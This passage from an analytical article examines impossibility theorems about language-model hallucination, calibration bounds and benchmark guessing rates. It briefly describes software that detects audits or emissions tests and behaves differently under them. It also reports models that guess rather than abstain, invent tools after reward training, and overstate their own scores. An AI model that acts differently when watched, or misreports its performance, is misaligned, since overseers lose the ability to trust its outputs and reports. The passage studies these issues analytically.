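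Another, more practical way round the problem is to make the system's output pass a check that the system can't alter. A theorem-proving program, for example, could keep rewriting its own search methods while everything it publishes has to pass a small, fixed proof checker like Lean's kernel. Its behaviour could then change endlessly without letting a false theorem through. Gumbau Mezquita treats such designs as sacrifices, because the system has given up the freedom to change everything about itself. That is a fair description, but for most purposes the sacrifice seems small.

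### Human auditors

Rice's theorem shows that no program can judge every program, but, as with the halting problem, the proof covers human auditors only if some program could do whatever they do. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's 1948 remark that a disciplined person with paper, a pencil and an eraser is "in effect a universal machine". The remark means that a person can carry out any program by hand, given enough time. It doesn't show that people have the same limits as computers.

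Rice's theorem applies to an auditor who follows a written procedure, because the procedure is a program. Whether it applies to an auditor who relies on judgement is still an open question. But no auditor can correctly answer a version of the question "Will you answer No to this question?" Suppose the software under review can read the auditor's published report, and it misbehaves if and only if the report calls it safe. Any definite verdict is then wrong. Keeping the software from reading the report prevents this. In a similar real case, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

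Panigrahy and Sharan extend their theorem about accurate, trusted systems from halting to every non-trivial property covered by Rice's theorem, including correctness and never entering a state defined as harmful. The extension requires that the system always stops, and that calling it doesn't by itself give a program the property.

If Rice's theorem does apply to people, replacing a program with a human inspector doesn't avoid its limits, just as the hallucination theorems give no reason to trust a human supervisor more than a model. In a related argument, Gumbau Mezquita claims that any AI supervisor capable of auditing a general AI system must itself be a general AI system, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end.

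A supervisor can be much simpler than what it supervises. For example, the program that checked the seL4 proof couldn't have designed a kernel. The weakness of such a supervisor is that it must reject whatever it can't follow. Gumbau Mezquita is right that no chain of supervisors produces an unconditional guarantee, since people still have to trust the last checker, as they do with every proof in mathematics.

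### Programs that never answer falsely

Once a ground truth is fixed, "never answers falsely" is a property of what a program computes. If "I don't know" doesn't count as false, the property is non-trivial, because a program that always says "I don't know" has it and a program that always says "Cusco" lacks it. So no program can examine every possible chatbot and report correctly whether it ever hallucinates. (If "I don't know" does count as an error, the result depends on the truth. When no program can calculate the ground truth, every program errs somewhere, so the property is trivial, and a checker that condemns every chatbot is always right.)

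Rice's theorem limits what an examiner can verify in general. It doesn't settle whether any particular chatbot hallucinates, and it would still hold if many chatbots never did. Inferring that something goes wrong because nobody can verify it in general is the same mistake that Banerjee and colleagues made about retrieval. A single false answer is enough to show that a chatbot hallucinates, so this is easy to establish for the chatbots people actually use. The theorem is an obstacle only to certifying that a chatbot will never hallucinate, and only if the certifier has to handle every chatbot that anyone could build.

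Rice's theorem also gives a result about answering questions when combined with the principle Imamura states about undecidable sets. For example, a chatbot that must say "yes" or "no" when asked whether a program ever answers "Lima" is wrong about some programs. Every other non-trivial property gives a similar fixed-truth result.

The triviality objection would apply to Rice's theorem at least as well as to the hallucination theorems, because the proof of Rice's theorem covers every program that examines programs, perhaps people too, and does not show how often they fail. Yet hardly anyone raises the objection there, because computer scientists state the theorem for all programs and hardly anyone takes it as a discovery about one kind of examiner. Designers of program-checking tools use it to decide whether their tools should give false alarms, miss some faults or accept only certain programs.

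People react a little differently to an impossibility result when someone names a particular product. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. Like the proof about file compression, his proof refutes advertisements for a perfect product but doesn't show that antivirus software is uniquely defective. Xu and colleagues' result likewise applies to all programs that always answer, although their title mentions language models.

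## Results that hold for some reasoners and not others

Many language models of the 1980s and 1990s were trigram models, which choose each word based only on the two words before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes a small theorem about them. A trigram model has to finish the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", where the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". The last two words are "out of" in both, so the model treats the sentences alike and is wrong at least half the time.

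The theorem assumes that the system uses only the previous two words. That is true of trigram models, but not of people or modern language models. Anyone who reads the whole sentence can get both endings right, so engineers who want to remove these errors know to let the system use more of the sentence.

The example suggests a criterion for which results avoid the triviality objection. A theorem is informative about language models if it relies on an assumption that they meet but some other reasoners don't, and the conclusion need not hold for those reasoners. We can call such an assumption discriminating.

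The condition about escaping matters because anyone could restate Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues as a theorem about systems that run on silicon chips. People don't run on silicon, but the conclusion would still hold for them because the proof doesn't use that assumption. A discriminating assumption doesn't have to single out language models, though. A theorem about everything that guesses is informative about language models if they guess and a cautious librarian doesn't.

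Theorem 3 meets the criterion if only false statements count as hallucinations, because a database that reports only its records is then exempt. But the theorem gives no error rate, and its proof constructs the ground truth to make the system fail. Other results do better in both respects.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala start from a conflict between predicting text and telling the truth. A phone keyboard predicts well when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a program uses the same predictions to write that a particular woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday, the sentence is almost certainly false.

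Their theorem concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large collection of text. It assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that all the statements it produces with a given probability, say one in a million, have that same average frequency in the kind of text it learned from.

Suppose a model learns from ten posts about people's lunches. One lunch appears in three posts, another appears in two, and five lunches appear in one post each, so half of the posts report a lunch that appears nowhere else. A rule that goes back to Turing uses this fraction to estimate how often the next post will report a lunch that isn't in the data, which here is about half the time. A calibrated model must then give about half of its probability to lunches it has never seen. It can't distinguish the real lunches among these from the vastly more numerous ones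 that never happened, so nearly all of that half goes to falsehoods.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound makes this exact. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n.

Here n is the number of training documents, M is the fraction of them whose fact appears only once, F is the number of true statements of the relevant kind, and H is the number of plausible false ones. Suppose a model is trained on a million posts, 400,000 of which report a lunch that no other post mentions. If the miscalibration is 0.02 and there are a billion plausible false lunches for each true one, the bound is 0.4 − 0.02 − 0.0000003 − 0.007, so the model invents at least 37% of the lunches it writes about.

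In Kalai and Vempala's theorem, the training data contain no errors and nobody prompts the model with a misleading question. The theorem does assume that all unseen statements have, on average, an equal chance of being true. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, as opposed to systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can work out from rules. They find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts.

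The theorem also does not explain invented books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most real publications appear many times in a large collection of text, so M is small for them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store them all. For birthdays, the bound is too weak to help because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one. The third term is then 300/364, or about 0.82, which is larger than any realistic value of M.

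One model that avoids hallucination only repeats facts from its training data. It never makes a false statement, but it gives no probability to the new lunches that will fill half of future posts. Its miscalibration is therefore at least one half, and the lower bound on its hallucination rate falls to about zero. Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than M, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum for all calibrated models. They warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to give better answers, can reduce hallucination but makes the model less calibrated.

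*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that models hallucinated less when they were deliberately miscalibrated to concentrate on facts they had learned well. The researchers also considered treating the bound as an exact formula, but the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The bound is therefore a minimum under stated conditions and a poor predictor of a particular model's error rate.

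Miscalibration doesn't always help a model avoid hallucination, since a model could be miscalibrated by inventing too much. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, look for a simpler property that makes hallucination unavoidable. They call it innovation, the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Suppose a model produces unseen statements 30% of the time, and one unseen statement in a thousand is true. If nothing in the data distinguishes the true ones, its expected hallucination rate is 29.97%, whichever unseen statements it prefers. Calibration matters because it forces a model to innovate when its data are incomplete. Das and Srivastava also prove that more training data alone can't eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates.

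Innovation distinguishes chatbots from databases well, but the framework defines truth oddly. Under its definition, a statement is a fact if it could appear in the source of the training data, and a hallucination otherwise. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate if it produced a true sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain. The result also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. This assumption fails for a program that knows the rules of arithmetic, which can innovate forever without making a mistake.

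### Producing answers and recognising them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, covers more kinds of error. Its proof uses a text generator as a classifier and tests it on a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the source of the training data and half errors chosen at random.

If there are E possible errors, the classifier accepts a statement when the generator gives it a probability above 1/E. The proof then goes as follows:

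1. Suppose the classifier accepts 5% of the errors. The generator gives each of these a probability above 1/E, so it produces them more than 5% of the time.
2. Suppose the classifier also rejects valid statements that make up 15% of real text. If the generator is calibrated, it produces statements that the classifier rejects about 15% of the time.
3. Few of those rejected statements can be valid, because each has a probability of at most 1/E and there are far fewer valid statements than errors. Nearly all of that 15% therefore consists of errors too.
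4. The generator's total error rate is at least about 20%. The classifier was wrong about 5% of one half of the mixture and 15% of the other, which is 10% overall, so the generator's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's.

The exact bound is

generator's error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the generator produces statements that the classifier accepts and how often such statements occur in real text. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave those statements too much or too little probability overall, it could improve its training score by scaling them all down or up.

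The method gives a useful bound for birthdays, where the earlier one failed. Suppose a model learns from 100 million questions about birthdays, and 20% of them are answered questions about people who appear only once. If the model is perfectly calibrated, then with at least 99% probability it gives a wrong date at least 18% of the time. Some calibrated model errs at most 20.1% of the time, so the bound is close to the best possible.

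Kalai and his co-authors point out that some models make no errors, such as one that always replies "I don't know" or one that repeats text from an error-free training set, much like the lookup table in Suzuki and colleagues' proof. Both are useless as models of language, and both have a large δ. If the substitution test replaces the language model with a database, Kalai's proof fails at step 2, which depends on calibration.

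The triviality objection therefore fails against this theorem. Kalai and his co-authors conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. Even there, the cause is training them to imitate a body of text from incomplete data.

The same bound can apply to a person. Suppose Maria reads the same 100 million questions and answers as the model, and her job is to imitate them, naming a date as often as the originals do. She can't work out the birthdays of people she has never read about, so she errs at least as often as a calibrated model does. The proof depends on missing information, so it doesn't matter whether a program could simulate her. But the bound applies only to people who answer this way. Hardly anyone has this job, and Maria herself would normally say that she doesn't know.

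Some results depend on the kind of reasoner. Kalai and his co-authors compare models with students who bluff in written exams because a blank gets no marks, and they observe that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school. Kalai and Vempala suggest another difference, which is that people know they can make up a new inequality, as long as it is correct, but not a new book title. They think models could learn this distinction too.

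### The consistent reasoning paradox

Consistency, like calibration, is an assumption that separates reasoners. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that must answer a problem correctly however people word it. The paper proves that if such a system always answers, it hallucinates infinitely often, even on problems that a more limited system gets right.

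One example is a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ per second. The task is to choose how long to give each treatment so that the total time is as short as possible. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, the patient should have only the second treatment, for two seconds. If both rates are 1/2, any split of the two seconds between the treatments is correct.

The difficulty comes from how a question can describe a number. Bastounis and colleagues follow Turing's 1936 definition and let a question describe a number with a program that calculates it to any desired accuracy. Many different programs describe 1/2. A simplified version of the problem, in which a₂ is always 1/2 and only a₁ varies, shows how the paradox arises.

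Suppose first that the question always uses the same description for any given value of a₁. A specialised program can then always answer correctly. It stores the description of 1/2 with a correct answer. Given any other description, it calculates a₁ more and more accurately until it can tell which rate is higher.

Now let the question use any description. The specialised program may meet an unfamiliar description of 1/2 and go on calculating forever, since it will never see a difference between the rates. A program that always answers has to commit itself after finitely many steps, and a prover can exploit this. Let G be any such program. The prover writes a description of a₁ that works like this:

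1. Run G on the question that contains this description. Until G answers, give 1/2 as the approximate value of a₁.
2. When G answers, look at how long it makes the first treatment. If the answer is one second or more, set a₁ very slightly below 1/2. Otherwise, set it very slightly above.

The change is too small to contradict the approximations the description has already produced. If a₁ is below 1/2, the patient should have none of the first treatment, but G prescribed at least a second of it. If a₁ is above 1/2, the patient should have only the first treatment, for almost two seconds, but G prescribed less than one. G is wrong either way, and anyone could find the right answer by running the description for long enough. As in Turing's proof about halting, the prover tailors the question to G without changing the facts.

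Bastounis and colleagues calculate that if the system under test is a MATLAB program, they can write such a question with at most 3,300 more characters than the program. They also prove that a system can avoid error if it accepts a time limit and replies either "I know", with a correct answer and a proof, or "I don't know". Given enough time, it answers every version of the problem except the one in which the rates are equal.

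The theorem therefore doesn't apply to every reasoner, because a system escapes it if it accepts only one wording of each problem or if it may abstain. The connection with people is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues argue that an artificial general intelligence, an AI on a par with humans, would have to pass for a person in conversation, and that people answer a question the same way however it is worded. They conclude that human-like intelligence brings human-like fallibility. Their example of human consistency is the question of whether Lisa, at 179 cm, is taller than John, at 178 cm. People do answer that consistently, but the theorem requires a system to accept numbers described by programs longer than its own code. Nobody can do that reliably, and people are free to say they don't know.

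One reply to the objection about length is that a human-level AI can't limit the length of its questions, because a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of a string of zeros ending in a 1, however long the string. This shows that some long questions are easy, but the argument requires people to be able to handle every long question. People's arithmetic mistakes have more ordinary causes, such as tiredness and carelessness.

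Bastounis and colleagues also claim that such an AI can't be "almost sure" of its answers. They prove that no randomised checker can judge each of the AI's answers with more than a 50% chance of being right. If one could, an ordinary program could work through the checker's possible coin tosses until one verdict had more than half of the probability, and that program would always be right. The proof rules out a guarantee for every possible question, but a checker could still be right on 95% of the questions people actually ask.

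They illustrate the paradox with ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced, which solved one version of the treatment problem and failed on another. The theorem doesn't explain these failures, because nobody wrote the questions using the chatbots' own code. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) acknowledges that current models don't strictly belong to the class of systems the theorem covers. He uses the theorem as one argument among several for rewarding models that abstain.

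### Limits on running time

A system can't solve a problem that needs more steps than it has, and some systems have more steps than others. Xu and colleagues use this fact to identify problems on which all polynomial-time models must hallucinate. These include listing strings, subset sum (whether some of the given numbers add up to a target), and satisfiability (whether a logical formula can be true). The results for the last two assume that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

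Assuming polynomial running time separates some reasoners from others, since a program with exponential time can solve all these problems. But the assumption doesn't favour people over models. A subset-sum problem with 60 numbers has about 10¹⁸ possible subsets, and a person who checked one per second would need 37 billion years. A better method splits the numbers into two groups of 30, lists about a billion sums for each group, and looks for a pair of sums that adds up to the target. A computer can do this in minutes, but a person with pen and paper, writing one sum per second without sleeping, would need 68 years just to make the lists.

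A language model that can write and run code does much better on this problem than a person without a computer. When the problem involves several hundred large numbers, no known method is fast enough for either of them to solve the hardest cases. The theorem also assumes that the reasoner always gives an answer, but a person or model that runs out of time can say so instead.

Sikka and Sikka make the more specific assumption that a language model does the same amount of computation for each token it produces, however hard the question is. According to their Theorem 1, a model will unavoidably hallucinate if its prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than the prompt length N. They count only one pass through the model, which takes about N²·d operations.

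Even for a single pass, Sikka and Sikka's example of matrix multiplication doesn't work. Multiplying two tables of 100 by 100 numbers in the usual way takes a million multiplications. The prompt has to include all 20,000 numbers, so N², the square of its length in tokens, is at least 400 million. Their proof cites the time-hierarchy theorem, by which some problems can be solved with more time but not with less, but this doesn't establish that any particular task is one of those problems. They also count an accidentally correct answer as a hallucination, so by their definition a model can hallucinate without giving a false answer.

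Another example is the travelling salesperson problem, in which a model has to check that a proposed route through 20 cities is the shortest. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and Sikka and Sikka specify that the checker may not use shortcuts. Without that restriction, a well-known method needs about 400 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in a few seconds but a person could not realistically do by hand. Sikka and Sikka also concede that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities".

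A model does a fixed amount of work per pass, which matters if it has to answer immediately. A person who had to answer difficult sums without a pause would also make mistakes. People can spend a second on an easy question and an hour on a hard one, and a model can do something similar by writing out intermediate steps. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably counts letters by spelling words out one letter at a time. This helps because models normally receive the word in pieces, such as D, EEP, SEE and K.

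Models don't necessarily use the extra time where theory would suggest. *LLM Complexity* (2026) tested five models on twelve tasks with lists of 10 to 100 items, without tools. The number of tokens the models used had little to do with how fast the tasks' worst-case running times grow. The study measured the length of answers, so it doesn't settle whether longer ones were more accurate. But it is a reason for caution in inferring a model's effort, or its errors, from a problem's complexity class.

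### Measured differences between models

The firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, which measures how often models guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answered wrongly, divided by the number it either answered wrongly or declined. In October and November 2026, the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

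Theorem 3 is true of all four models, so it can't explain why one of them guesses about fifteen times as often as another. A universal law can explain a difference if it includes a quantity that varies between cases. Gravity acts on every ball, for example, but the time a ball takes to fall depends on the height of the window it is dropped from. Theorem 3 has no quantity that is larger for GPT-6.2 Astra than for Gemini 4 Argon.

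The calibration theorems do contain quantities that vary, namely the fraction of facts that appear once and the degree of miscalibration. They don't predict these four rates either, since the models have all been through post-training. But they suggest that the spread could come from differences in how willing the models are to answer when unsure.

A low hallucination rate doesn't always mean a better model. Suppose model X answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16, while model Y answers 40 correctly, gets 2 wrong and declines 58. The hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus declines, is 60% for X and about 3% for Y. Yet X scores 36 and Y scores 38 on the test's main index, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and doesn't penalize declining.

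In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest hallucination rate on the test, at 1%. It can't know much, and it probably declined to answer nearly everything it didn't know. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. Earlier in the year, Artificial Analysis listed the highest accuracy as 57% and the lowest hallucination rate as 17%. Both figures improved within months, with no change in the theorems about hallucination.

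Developers' choices about training and testing are a more promising explanation. Kalai and his co-authors examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than declining to answer. They propose telling models to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering improves the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. (They give the penalty for a threshold of 75% as 2 points, but their formula gives 3.) In a later Nature article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again attribute hallucinations to a combination of next-word prediction and tests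 that reward guessing.

Ravikumar describes evidence that training matters. Kirichenko and colleagues found that extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse on average at abstaining when they should. Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, made models more likely to invent tools they didn't have, even when they trained only on mathematics problems. Ravikumar attributes this to training that rewarded models for always producing a number. Researchers can test this explanation by rewarding abstention and seeing whether the errors decrease.

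### People and models on the same questions

TruthfulQA, published by Stephanie Lin and colleagues in 2021, tested people and language models on the same 817 questions about subjects on which many people hold false beliefs. People answered 94% of the questions truthfully and the best model 58%, with "I don't know" counted as truthful. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which the researchers attributed to their being better at imitating popular misconceptions. Those models are now obsolete, but people did much better than they did even though the theorems that cover every finite reasoner applied to both.

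In 2025 Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported experiments in which people and four chatbots estimated their own scores before and after tasks such as answering trivia questions and identifying drawings. Both groups tended to be overconfident beforehand. Afterward, people usually moved their estimates closer to their actual scores, while the chatbots generally didn't. On average, Google's Gemini identified fewer than one of 20 drawings, then estimated that it had identified about 14.

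This difference matters for abstention, because a reasoner that can't tell when it has failed doesn't know when to say "I don't know". Developers can also try to reduce the difference, as the fall in guessing rates on AA-Omniscience during 2026 suggests.
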